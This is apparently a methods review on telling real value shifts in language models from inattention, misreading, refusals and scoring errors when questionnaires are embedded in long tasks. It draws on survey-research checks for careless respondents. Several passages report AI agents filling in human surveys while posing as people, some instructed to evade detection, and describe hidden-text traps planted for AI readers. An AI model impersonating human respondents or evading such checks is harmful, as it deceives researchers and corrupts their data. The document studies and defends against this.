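# Attention checks, comprehension checks and format failures in questionnaires given to language models during other tasks

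## What can go wrong when a model answers a questionnaire during another task?

Researchers who want to know what values or character a language model expresses often give it a questionnaire, usually one that psychologists wrote for people. Most researchers ask each question with little or no other text in the prompt. In ordinary use, however, a coding assistant may have code and error messages from hours of work in its context when its user asks for an opinion. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) argued in *Stick to your Role!* that answers to bare prompts may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in such settings. Some researchers therefore put their questions inside a long, unrelated task and look for changes in the answers.

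A *probe* is a question about the model's values or character, placed inside a long, unrelated task called the *host task*. *Load* is what the host task adds around the probe: irrelevant text, similar material, or a second job to do at the same time.

When a model's questionnaire answers change during another task, its values may have shifted, or it may have ignored the question, interpreted it differently, declined to answer, or replied in a form the scoring program could not read. Survey researchers have worked for over thirty years on the related problem of people who tick boxes without reading, and their trap questions and consistency checks are a natural place to start.

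### What the model receives

A model receives the instructions, host task, probe and answer scale as one continuous text, even though the experimenter sees them as separate parts. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), in which models played respondents to the European Social Survey, includes a simple example. The prompt describes a 52-year-old married woman in a big German city, asks whether most people can be trusted, gives a 0–10 scale, and tells the model to reply with a single number. If fifty pages of host task come before the question, they are part of the same text, and the model can tell where the task ends and the questionnaire starts only from the wording and the markers between turns.

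The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a setting called temperature is 0, the software picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks with some randomness. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists temperature and unannounced changes of model version among the reasons the same prompt can produce different answers on different days.

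The amount of variation between identical runs differs a good deal. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs, even with random sampling. The European Social Survey study ran one condition twice unchanged, and the correlation between simulated and real country averages changed by 0.06 for the median question and by 0.19 for the worst. Comparing a single run alone with a single run under load is therefore likely to show some difference even if the load has no effect.

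Most of the questions are *Likert items*, statements that the respondent answers on an ordered scale, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Questionnaires usually add or average several items to get a scale score. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) used a questionnaire with six items for each of five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. Each item is answered from 1 to 6, so the score for each concern ranges from 6 to 36. Recording a single answer as 1 instead of 6 lowers the score by five points, which is at least one standard deviation on any of the five scales among the 1,282 Norwegians in the comparison sample.

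### The basic experiment

The basic experiment is to give a model the same probes alone and during another task, score both sets of replies by the same rules, and compare the scores.

In an early study, Kovač and colleagues put questionnaire items into short conversations. They opened with a message such as "Tell me a joke", let two copies of a model exchange three messages, and then sent one item from a 40-item values questionnaire as the next message. Each item went to a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another. They then compared how each model ranked ten values after conversations about jokes, chess, grammar, history and poems. When the models had no character to play, the most stable of the 21 ranked the values in much the same order each time (an average correlation of 0.84), while the average for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 base model was 0.17. These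 models are now old, but small talk can still change newer models' scores. In the eating-disorder simulations, scores rose over nine neutral exchanges for four of five models.

For long sessions the clearest design comes from Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*. They took real sessions with coding assistants, one of them 1,242 user turns long, and copied the text at various points. To each copy they added a line that set the coding aside for a moment, and then a probe such as a question about the model's favourite programming language. They recorded the reply and threw the copy away, so that the questions never disturbed the session itself. In outline:

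reply = model(session text + framing line + probe)

The comparison condition replaces the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. This is a better control than an empty prompt because it separates the effect of the session's content from the effect of having a lot of text come first. One model said it had no preference among programming languages after the filler but chose Python after the real session. 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how well replies kept to the usual assistant manner. But when five judge models scored replies from a wider collection of 57 sessions, they disagreed even on the direction of the average change, so part of the result came from the judge models themselves.

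Some shifts in answers do look real. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options, either as a standalone question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The setting changed the choices far more than rewording or temperature did. But the writing tasks were directly related to the choices, because the model was choosing what to write. Showing a real shift during an unrelated task would need separate evidence.

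### One probe, six replies

Suppose a probe reads "I would accept correction from my developers", with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When the probe is given on its own, the model answers 5 every time. The host task is to proofread a long software manual, to which several developers have suggested corrections, and to list the problems by number. A scoring script takes the first digit in each reply. Published studies use similar rules. The European Social Survey study took the first number in the text, and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used a leading digit when the answer included words.

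| What happened | Reply under load | Script records |
|---|---|---|
| Considered answer | "5" | 5 |
| Answer without regard to the item | "3", as for every other item | 3 |
| Answer to a misread item | "2, because most of the developers' corrections to chapter four are wrong." | 2 |
| Refusal | "I don't have attitudes that I could place on a 1-to-5 scale." | 1 |
| Wrong format | "1. Strongly agree" | 1 |
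| Cut off before the answer | "The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Considering the" | 1 |

None of the replies in the last five rows shows that the model became less willing to accept correction, even though the recorded scores make it look two to four points less willing. If the model had considered the item and answered 2, that would have been a *value shift*, meaning a real change in its answer to an item it has read and understood. The script would have stored that 2 in the same way as the 2 that came from the muddle about chapter four.

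Published work describes a counterpart to each of these failures, mostly in models that had no other task to do. Andersen and Dichas found that one Norwegian model almost always answered "1" until they ended the prompt with the Norwegian word for "Answer:". The model apparently favored "1" because that digit has the lowest ID in its vocabulary. Three of their six models failed two control items with obvious intended answers. Answers that barely varied between items sometimes averaged close to the human scores, so a plausible average doesn't prove that a model's answers depended on the items.

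A model can misread the scale as well as the statement. When the same researchers reversed the labels, so that 1 meant high, one model's chance of passing the control items fell from 99% to 30%. It had probably been following the position of the digits and ignoring the labels.

There is also evidence that the load of a second task itself causes misreading. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into odd sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and then asked who had blended whom. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more often chose the sensible reading over the literal one when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% correct throughout. Four other models did about equally badly in both conditions. If the same thing happens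 with questionnaires, a statement that runs against expectation ("I would resist correction") is more likely to be misread than the one in the table. This is an inference, since the experiment contained no questions about values.

Refusals are common when people give personality tests to models. In *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, Ai, He and colleagues (2024) asked for ratings from 1 to 7 and got some replies that began with an apology and "as an AI language model". How much a refusal distorts the results depends on the script that extracts the answers. A script that took the last digit would record the refusal in the table as a 5, and the researcher would report that the model firmly accepted correction when it had declined to answer.

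A small change of wording can make a model stop following the answer format. In the European Social Survey study, a Llama model given first-person descriptions ("I live in Germany") gave readable answers 99.99% of the time. With third-person descriptions, only 77% of 863,100 scheduled replies were readable. Some of the failures were blocks of code, some repeated the scale without choosing from it, and some put a stray number in front of a valid answer. Working on a real task first can also lead to format failures. After a long coding session, the Anthropic models in Ding and colleagues' main comparison more often broke an instruction to output one command and nothing else, though newer models tended to keep to strict formats.

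The same sessions made several models from other companies write far more, in the worst cases ten times as much or more. Experimenters usually cap the length of a reply, so a cap that is generous for a probe asked alone may cut off the answer when the probe is asked during a host task. This is also an inference; in the European Social Survey study, which had no host task, the failed replies were short and none came near the limit.

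Discarding invalid replies is better than guessing the intended answers, but it can shift the average if the missing answers would have differed from the rest.

These errors can matter even when they are rare. For *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise a document. In half of the sessions, a simulated manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without saying what was wrong. The models then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7, and those whose work had been repeatedly rejected expressed less faith in the system, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points (2% to 5% of the scale). If one reply in thirty were recorded as 1 when the model meant 5, the average would fall by 0.13. The researchers describe no check on whether the models had understood the items or whether the replies were recorded correctly. I doubt that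 recording errors explain the whole result, because the largest effect was a rise in agreement that society needs radical restructuring, and stray 1s would lower that average. But it is hard to tell from the averages how much such errors contributed.

### How far the comparison with careless people goes

Survey researchers use *careless responding* to mean answering without regard to what the items say. Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, stress that it takes opposite forms. Some careless people answer too consistently, choosing the same option throughout or repeating a pattern such as 1, 2, 1, 2, while others jump around the scale. Faking is different, because people who fake have to read an item to know which false answer to give. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, also count people as careless if they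 read the items but pay them too little attention. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* likewise distinguishes between not reading an item and not processing it fully, a distinction worth keeping for models.

The comparison with human respondents works well for patterns of answers. Ai and colleagues had to discard models for two patterns that a survey researcher would recognise immediately. Some models gave the same number throughout, and others never answered below the midpoint, or never above it, on a questionnaire that mixed statements worded in opposite directions.

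Denison and Wiernik trace carelessness in people to a lack of motivation, and *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* connects it with long questionnaires and the burden of answering repeatedly. The evidence on models does not require boredom or fatigue as an explanation. Andersen and Dichas put every item to the model in a fresh conversation, so the model's flat answers cannot have come from fatigue from earlier items.

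Extra load can also lower a model's accuracy without fatigue. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, kept each reasoning problem fixed and changed only its surroundings. When five open models also had to count keywords, their average accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 88.3% to 82.2%. It did not fall when they had to hold three words in memory instead. Competition from the second task explains this well enough. Even "limited capacity" may be too strong an explanation. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that one kind of second task disrupted counting in Claude Sonnet 5 and that another kind disrupted it in Gemini 3.7 Flash, though the evidence for Gemini was weaker. The results did not show whether the cause was a shared resource or some other sort of interference.

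Warning survey participants that they will lose their payment if they answer carelessly works by motivating them, so there is little reason to expect it to help much with models. Checks that use only the answers can still be applied to models, because they do not depend on why the answers went wrong.

A model always processes every word of a probe, whereas a person can skip a question. Saying that a model didn't "read" an item therefore means that the item's content made no difference to the answer.

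Before interpreting a score, a researcher has to establish that the model read the item, in the sense above, that it understood "correction" to mean correction of the model and 5 to mean agreement, and that the script correctly recorded the answer or the lack of one. It makes sense to check the recording first, because the reply to any check on reading or understanding passes through the same script.

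## How do survey researchers detect careless answers, and how well do the checks work?

Survey researchers look for carelessness in two ways. They can add questions to which every attentive person should give the same answer, and they can search the completed answers for patterns that attentive people rarely produce. The evidence on how well these checks work comes from people and from computer simulations of people.

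### Questions with a known answer

An *instructed-response item* tells the respondent which option to choose. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, put "For this question, please select number two to demonstrate your attention" among ordinary statements about behaviour at work. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, use a standard account in which a person understands a question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment and picks an option. An instructed-response item requires no recall or judgment, so anyone who reads it can pass without thinking about the real questions.

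A *bogus item* looks like the other statements but is false of everyone, for example "I was born on February 30th". Another, from Welz and Alfons's *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023), is "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". To answer such an item, an attentive person has to recall something and judge it. But attentive people sometimes have reasons for giving the wrong answer. An exhausted employee, for example, may agree with "I work fourteen months in a year" as a joke.

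In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced a longer check. An *instructional manipulation check* is a block of instructions that ends by telling the reader not to answer the question below in the normal way. In the version Kung and colleagues used, the question seems to be about facilities at work, but the last sentence of the instructions says to type "I read the instructions" in the box. People who read every question but skim the instructions will fail.

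Researchers can also repeat an item, for example by putting "I enjoy meeting new people" on both page 2 and page 9, and compare the answers. On a five-point scale, someone answering at random gives the same answer twice 20% of the time. If the researcher accepts answers up to one point apart, that person passes 52% of the time. Someone who *straight-lines* (chooses the same option throughout) always passes.

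Some researchers ask people how much effort they made. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) describes a survey of online workers that included the statement "I am not reading the questions in this survey". Questions like this depend on careless people reading them and answering honestly.

### Patterns in the finished answers

The simplest statistical measure is the longest run of identical answers. It detects straight-lining but misses people who answer at random, whose runs are short, and people who alternate 1, 2, 1, 2, whose longest run is one. It can also flag honest answers when all the statements point the same way, since a helpful employee might strongly agree with ten descriptions of helpfulness in a row. A long run is more suspicious when some of the statements are worded in the opposite direction.

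Questionnaires usually measure each trait with several items, and *even-odd consistency* checks whether a person answers those items consistently. Suppose a questionnaire has ten scales of six items each. For each person, the researcher averages the odd-numbered and even-numbered items of each scale separately, then correlates the ten pairs of averages. An attentive person who scores high on kindness and low on orderliness will tend to do so in both halves. Random answers give a correlation near zero, but so can the answers of an attentive person with similar levels of every trait.

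Researchers can use pairs of opposite items in a similar way. Curran's *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (2016) distinguishes pairs with opposite meanings, such as happy and sad, from pairs that a researcher picks because people's answers to them are negatively correlated. Across many such pairs, an attentive person's answers should show a strong negative correlation, while random answers again give a value near zero. No correlation can be computed for someone who ticks 3 throughout, because their answers don't vary. The researcher has to decide how to treat this missing value, or the check may miss the most obvious careless respondent in the sample.

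*Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a person's whole set of answers is:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the person's answers, m is the list of average answers in the sample, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the answers vary and how they vary together. For example, answers to an item about being happy and an item about being sad might correlate at −0.8. Someone one standard deviation above average on happiness and one below on sadness then gets a D² of 1.1. Someone one standard deviation above average on both gets 10, although neither answer is rare by itself. The measure is therefore good at finding random answers when the items are closely related. It often misses a person who ticks the middle option throughout, because those answers are often close to average on every item.

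Response time is probably the most widely used measure, according to Curran. It assumes that nobody can answer properly in less than some minimum time. A person who finishes a hundred items in a minute hasn't read them, whatever pattern their answers form. But a long response time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the person may have left the survey open while doing something else.

### Estimates of carelessness depend on the tool

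Curran puts the average share of careless respondents at around 10%. In the studies that Shamon and Berning review, the share ranges from 3.5% in one by Johnson to 46% in Oppenheimer and colleagues' work and as many as 78% in one by Mancosu and colleagues. The studies used different samples and different checks. Mancosu and colleagues hid the crucial instruction in a long block of text. A person can fail that kind of check while reading every ordinary item with care, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of how many answers to the rest of the survey are worthless.

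Even a modest share of careless respondents can move an average. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3. If attentive people average 4.6 and one respondent in ten answers at random, the overall average falls by 0.16 points. Random answers therefore make strong, widely held opinions look weaker than they are. They also weaken the correlations between items and make real effects easier to miss, as Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019) point out.

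In 2012 Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig compared the tools in a widely cited paper. They gave a long online survey to undergraduates, who took part for course credit, and checked the same students with special items, consistency measures, outlier distance, response time and self-reported diligence. About 10% to 12% of the students appeared careless. Some had answered more or less at random and others had kept repeating the same answer, and finding the two groups took different measures. In a second study, they planted random answers in simulated data and found that how well each measure worked depended heavily on the nature of the data.

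Two measures can therefore disagree even when both work. Curran notes that a person flagged by one technique may even be less likely to be flagged by another. For example, someone who ticks 4 throughout has the longest possible run of identical answers, but also perfect agreement between repeated items. Curran advises applying several measures in series, using each to remove the kind of carelessness it detects best.

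The design of the questionnaire matters as much as the choice of statistic. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis tested automatic detection on nine real datasets that still included the careless respondents. Simple linear methods worked well when the survey had groups of overlapping items, because random answers disrupted the expected correlations between them. There are few such correlations when every item measures something different. Their results have a circularity that is hard to avoid in this field, because nobody knows for certain who was inattentive. Researchers mostly judge the statistical measures by whether they agree with attention checks, which are sometimes wrong too.

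### Why one failed check is weak evidence

In an experiment published in 2014, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances showed how much the results of different checks can differ. Participants read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety, and then said whether the rally should go ahead. The survey also contained four checks in random order, one before the article and three after it. Each looked like an ordinary question but told people to choose particular options. One question, about favourite colours, told them to pick red and green whatever they liked.

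Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, report the results for one wave of the survey:

| Check | Passed | Correlation with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred websites | 69% | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| Political interest | 73% | 0.42 to 0.47 |
| Favourite colour | 81% | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Current feelings | 81% | 0.41 to 0.44 |

These correlations are modest for questions meant to measure the same thing. They imply that about 57% of people who failed the website check passed the colour check. Even between the colour and feelings checks, which were equally easy, about 45% of people who failed one passed the other. A researcher using only one check would have labelled a noticeably different set of people as inattentive depending on the check.

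Nakamura and Imai explain why a single check can misclassify people. Attentive people sometimes misread an instruction or click the wrong box, and inattentive people sometimes choose the right answer by luck. Attention also varies over time, and a single check measures it at only one moment.

Even if attentive people rarely fail a check, they can make up a large share of those who do. Suppose that 100 people in a sample of 1,000 answer at random on a five-point scale, so that 80 of them fail an instructed-response item, and that 5% of the 900 attentive people, or 45, fail it by accident. More than a third of the people who failed were paying attention. If the researcher adds a second check and the errors on the two are unrelated, 64 careless people and only about two attentive ones fail both.

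The checks' errors are often related, though. A straight-liner who always picks 4 will pass every item that says "select four" and fail every one that says "select two", so it helps to vary the required answer. Nakamura and Imai prove that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate what share of people were attentive, provided the checks' errors are unrelated among people with the same true attention and background. When they applied their method to the rally experiment, they estimated that the article had a larger effect among attentive people than in the whole sample or among those who passed the checks.

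Requiring people to answer every question correctly can also be too strict. Nakamura and Imai also reanalysed an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. The estimated share who had taken in the tips was higher than 66%.

*Attention checks and how to use them* (2023) recommends using more than one check, especially in long surveys, along with response times for individual items. It advises against long instructional manipulation checks and prefers checks that participants are unlikely to notice. There is still no agreed cutoff. Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys*, list both thresholds and validation among the problems, and warn that removing people who seem inattentive can itself introduce bias.

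### Finding the point where carelessness begins

Most of these measures give each person one score for the whole questionnaire. That wastes information if someone answers 200 items properly and then gives up. Welz and Alfons's method, CODERS, estimates the item at which a person stopped paying attention.

The method computes two numbers for every answer. To get one of them, a small neural network compresses each person's answers into a few values, roughly one per trait, and then tries to rebuild the answers from those values. The network learns how answers normally go together, so it rebuilds random ones badly. The error for an item is

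RE = ((actual answer − rebuilt answer) / (number of options − 1))²

If a person answers 5 where the network's reconstruction gives 2, the error on a five-point scale is (3/4)², or 0.56. The other number is the length of any repeating pattern containing the answer, including patterns such as 1, 3, 1, 3 that a count of identical answers would miss.

CODERS then compares the averages of these numbers before and after each item. If the largest difference passes a strict statistical threshold, the item where it occurs becomes the estimated starting point.

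Welz and Alfons tested this method on simulated answers from 500 people to a 300-item personality questionnaire, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Among the careless respondents the method found, its estimate of where carelessness began was off by two or three items on average. It rarely flagged attentive people as careless. When carelessness could begin anywhere from item 30 to item 270, it missed 18% to 26% of careless respondents.

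That total combines very different detection rates for different kinds of carelessness. CODERS found nearly everyone who straight-lined or repeated a pattern, but it missed more than half of those who switched to random answers. It missed about three quarters of those who switched in the first half of the questionnaire, even at the most lenient threshold. With 60 items instead of 300, it found very few random answerers. The older measures did no better on the same data, so the difficulty seems to come from random answering itself rather than from CODERS.

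A host task with five or ten probes gives far too few answers to locate a change this way, which seriously limits the method's use in experiments with language models. The method also assumes that people who become careless stay careless, whereas a model might mishandle one probe during a difficult step and answer the next one normally.

### Do the checks change the answers?

A good check needs an unmistakable right answer, which makes it easy to recognise as a trap. People who notice it may conclude that the researchers are testing them and think harder about everything that follows. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz gave some participants an instructional manipulation check before a reasoning task. According to Kung and colleagues' summary, those participants spent longer on the task and relied less on intuition,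 whether or not they had seen such checks before.

If the extra thought also changes questionnaire answers, it changes those of the attentive people whose data the researcher keeps. A consistent shift in one direction would not average out over many studies, as random carelessness might. Kung and colleagues tested for this with 816 American full-time workers in two studies. All answered a 24-item scale about helpful and conscientious behaviour at work, rating each item from 1 to 7.

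In the first study, with 451 people, a randomly chosen group saw two instructed-response items among the 24. Their average was 5.64, against 5.54 for the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. The items also related to one another in the same way in both groups, which suggests that people understood them in the same way. Only one item had a different baseline. In the second study, with 365 people, one group answered an instructional manipulation check before the scale. The two groups' averages were 5.33 and 5.29, and the tests again found no meaningful difference.

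This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out small effects. Given the first study's sample size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a little over 0.2 points. The shifts in political answers among overworked models were about that size, also on a seven-point scale. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Kung and colleagues dropped 21 people who failed the checks in the first study, and those people had lower averages. Nobody in the group without checks could be dropped for failing them. Including the 21 people did not change the overall pattern.

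Kung and colleagues also say that their items were simple and concrete, such as not taking extra breaks, and that checks might have more effect on complex or ambiguous items. Most statements about a model's values, such as "I would accept correction from my developers", are closer to the second kind because they leave a good deal to interpret.

Other studies give little reason to think that checks do harm. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, found that an earlier check did not reduce the effect of a question's context on people's answers. Shamon and Berning randomly gave checks to some members of two online panels, one paid and one unpaid. They asked about fair and adequate earnings in several answer formats to estimate how accurately people were reporting their views. The checks seemed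 to motivate people and improve the quality of their answers.

A check that improves answers is helpful in an ordinary survey, but in a comparison between two conditions, a check that improves answers in only one of them creates a difference by itself. The safest design is to use the same checks in both conditions and run some sessions without any.

### What the tools take for granted

Every tool depends on some fact about human respondents, and several of those facts do not hold for language models. The comparisons in the right-hand column are based on how models work, not on experiments.

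| Tool | What it assumes about people | What differs for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item | Attention to this item carries over to its neighbours | Each item may go to a separate copy of the conversation |
| Bogus item | The statement is plainly false of everyone | A model has no birthday, so declining to answer may be reasonable |
| Instructional manipulation check | Reading long instructions takes effort that careless people avoid | A model processes the whole prompt every time |
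| Repeated items, even-odd consistency, opposite pairs | One stable person gives all the answers | Random sampling can change the answer between identical runs |
| Self-reported effort | People know how hard they tried and will admit it | The report is one more generated answer, with nothing to confirm it |
| Longest run of identical answers | Attentive people vary their answers | A model may consistently reject every statement about having feelings |
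| Mahalanobis distance | A large sample of people sets a normal range | Repeated runs of one model are not a population, and human norms may not fit |
| Response time | Reading takes a minimum time | Speed depends on hardware, server traffic and the length of the reply |
| Detection of a starting point | One long questionnaire, with a lasting change partway through | A host task may contain only a few probes, and failures may come and go |

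## Can an instructed-response item show that a model is attending to the questionnaire?

The instructed-response item is the easiest of these tools to add to a prompt, and current models almost always pass it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys without human help and used OpenAI's o4-mini to choose the answers. A prompt of about 500 words gave the model an invented person to play. Westwood took 20 attention checks from published papers and ran each one 300 times. The model made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made none on 18 of the 20 checks. It did just as well on bogus items. For example, it never said it had visited the moon.

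Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied people who use chatbots to fill in surveys. They gave the comprehension question from their own survey to ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all three answered it correctly. Yet only 67% of the participants they suspected of using a chatbot got it right, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin guess that the suspected users let the chatbot write the long answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

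None of these models was doing a long host task at the same time. But an item this easy on its own may stay easy during a host task demanding enough to disrupt answers to other questions.

### What a pass shows

An instructed-response item contains its own answer. To pass "For this item, select 2", a model has to find the instruction and copy a digit, but to answer the probe "I would accept correction from my developers", it has to produce an answer from the statement and the scale. A model that, under load, answers 3 to every statement about values but still obeys any direct command to output a digit would pass every instructed-response item in the questionnaire. In people, both kinds of item require the effort of reading the page, so passing one is some evidence of attention to the other. There is no reason to assume the same link in a model.

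On a questionnaire about the wish to see society thrown into chaos, Westwood's program averaged 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7 and never endorsed two of the items, whichever person it was playing. Westwood suspects an interaction between the invented person and the model's safety training. The model may have considered each statement and rejected it, or any mention of chaos may have triggered the same low number. The program's 99.8% pass rate on attention checks is consistent with both explanations.

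The control items that Andersen and Dichas used are closer to a real probe, because the model has to judge what they say. On their scale from 1 to 6, a model passed if it answered 3 or lower on an item that called for a low answer and 4 or higher on one that called for a high answer. A model that gives the same digit to everything can't pass, and one that picks digits at random passes 25% of the time. Andersen and Dichas also calculated the chance of a pass from the probabilities the model assigned to each digit. This is more precise than counting passes, since a fall from 99.9% to 97% would be hard to see in a few dozen runs. Those probabilities aren't available for many models, though. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, could get them for only seven of the 25.

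### Why an attentive model can fail

Suppose the host task is to proofread a software manual that contains the sentence "For this item, select 2." The model should check that sentence for errors instead of following it.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, tested for this kind of confusion by asking models to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that itself looked like a task, such as a maths problem or a request for code. Even the most advanced models they tested often failed to do what the user wanted, and telling them to keep the instruction separate from the text did not remove the problem. Obeying a check inside a document may therefore be a mistake, and a model that is good at avoiding this mistake will fail the check.

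Some survey researchers now write instructions intended for AI systems. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put instructions to give an unlikely answer in transparent text, which people can't see but a program reading the page can. Two such tests were among the five that worked best. Under 2% of people failed each one by obeying the hidden text, compared with more than 40% of runs by commercial AI agents. An agent that did not obey may have missed the instruction, or found it and treated it as a trap. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the researchers had told the agents how to avoid detection.

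A higher-priority instruction can also decide the answer. Westwood's survey asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time, and seven of nine models in a wider comparison did too. They had to read the item closely to give that answer, and they gave it because their main prompt told them to respond as a person would. For the same reason, the program declined every request to write code in the old programming language FORTRAN. A researcher who scored these items for correctness would conclude that the model couldn't follow a simple condition or write a simple program.

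Xu and Malkin found something similar with browser agents, programs that operate web pages for a user. Anthropic's Claude agent completed their ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts. When they added a page asking for the real opinions of real people, it completed none of 30. Perplexity's agent finished that version seven times, each time choosing the answer that it could not guarantee it would avoid using AI. Both agents had evidently registered the request, so a script that counted unanswered questions as inattention would have wrongly marked Claude as inattentive.

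A researcher can avoid much of this ambiguity by putting the check in the user's message, next to the probe and outside any document, and by saying that the model itself should answer. Checking for conflicts with standing instructions also helps. If the host task allows only shell commands as output, a model that refuses to print "2" is following its instructions.

### Load is more than length

To know whether a check is sensitive enough, a researcher has to know how much the host task disrupts the model. The best controlled evidence comes from CogLoadBench, the test problems Gupta and colleagues used to measure the effect of counting keywords. They changed how each problem was presented in five ways, one at a time: adding more irrelevant problems, making the irrelevant problems resemble the target, adding a second task, shuffling the order of the statements, and replacing a stated fact with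 one the model had to infer. Every prompt repeated the target question at the end and told the model to answer only that question.

The problems were arithmetic word problems, chains of events ("A becomes B, B becomes C") in which the model had to trace the last item back to the first, and analogies with a hidden rule. The table gives average accuracy over five open models, with 200 problems of each type in each comparison.

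| Presentation | Word problems | Chains of events | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 88.3% | 97.2% | 45.0% |
| Remember three words | 88.5% | 95.9% | 38.5% |
| Count the word "the" | 82.2% | 94.8% | 40.8% |
| Multiply two numbers | 85.1% | 94.3% | 38.6% |
| Statements in order | 89.5% | 97.9% | 49.7% |
| Shuffled within each problem | 76.3% | 95.4% | 29.0% |
| Shuffled across problems | 55.1% | 83.7% | 18.5% |

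The second tasks usually lowered accuracy by a few points. Shuffling often lowered it far more, although it added no text. Mixing up the statements of ten word problems lowered accuracy by 34 points, whereas going from one word problem to 20 in their normal order lowered it by only 2.5.

Gupta and colleagues also tested directly whether a prompt's length reveals its load. They measured how well length distinguished low-load from high-load prompts in matched pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length scored 1 when the load consisted of extra problems, which almost necessarily make a prompt longer. It scored 0.79 for second tasks and between 0.49 and 0.50 for similar distractors, shuffling and missing information. Readers can therefore infer little about how hard the model's situation was from knowing that a probe came "after 100,000 tokens".

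When models had to remember three words, four of the five lost between 1 and 6 points on word problems, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.5, so the average showed no apparent effect. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of load separately for each model.

These five models are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and CogLoadBench measured accuracy on problems with one right answer. It contains no questions about values. In a separate test on real documents, Gupta and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 along with two Qwen models. When they surrounded the relevant part of a legal contract with many unrelated passages, the four models' average score fell by 27 points, to 47.5 out of 100. Load is therefore unlikely to be a problem only for small models, but this result is also about accuracy. Nobody has shown that a load that lowers scores on contracts by 27 points also changes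 a model's answers about accepting correction.

### How hard a check has to be

The ceiling problem can be put in a formula. Let a be the share of runs in which the model properly takes in the questionnaire, s the pass rate in those runs, and g the pass rate in the other runs. Then

pass rate = a × s + (1 − a) × g

If load lowers a and leaves s and g alone, the pass rate falls by

(fall in a) × (s − g)

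Suppose load lowers a from 1 to 0.8, so that the content of the statements makes no difference to the answers in one run out of five. Suppose also that the model passes an easy check 100% of the time when it takes in the questionnaire (s = 1) and 99% of the time when it doesn't (g = 0.99), because it can still copy a digit. Load then lowers the pass rate on this check from 100% to 99.8%. On a harder check with s = 0.95 and g = 0.35, the pass rate falls from 95% to 83%. With 100 runs in each condition, load would produce about 12 extra failures on the harder check and probably none on the easy one.

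A near-perfect pass rate under load can therefore mean that a is close to 1, or only that s and g are close together. The researcher can tell these apart only if the same check has failed under another condition, such as when the probe statements are removed or scrambled.

A check can also be too difficult. Accuracy on the analogies in CogLoadBench was only 45% to 50% before any second task or shuffling, so a single wrong answer on a problem like that is very weak evidence about attention. Load may also lower s, since a difficult check is itself a small task and the host task can interfere with it. A model might then fail the check after handling the simpler probe well. A reasonable target is a check that the model passes in roughly 95% of runs without load and that gives varying results at the load used in the study. The 95% is my own rough figure, and the right one will depend on how many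 runs the researcher can do.

### A design with three checks

No study has tested the design that follows. It rests on reasoning from the evidence above.

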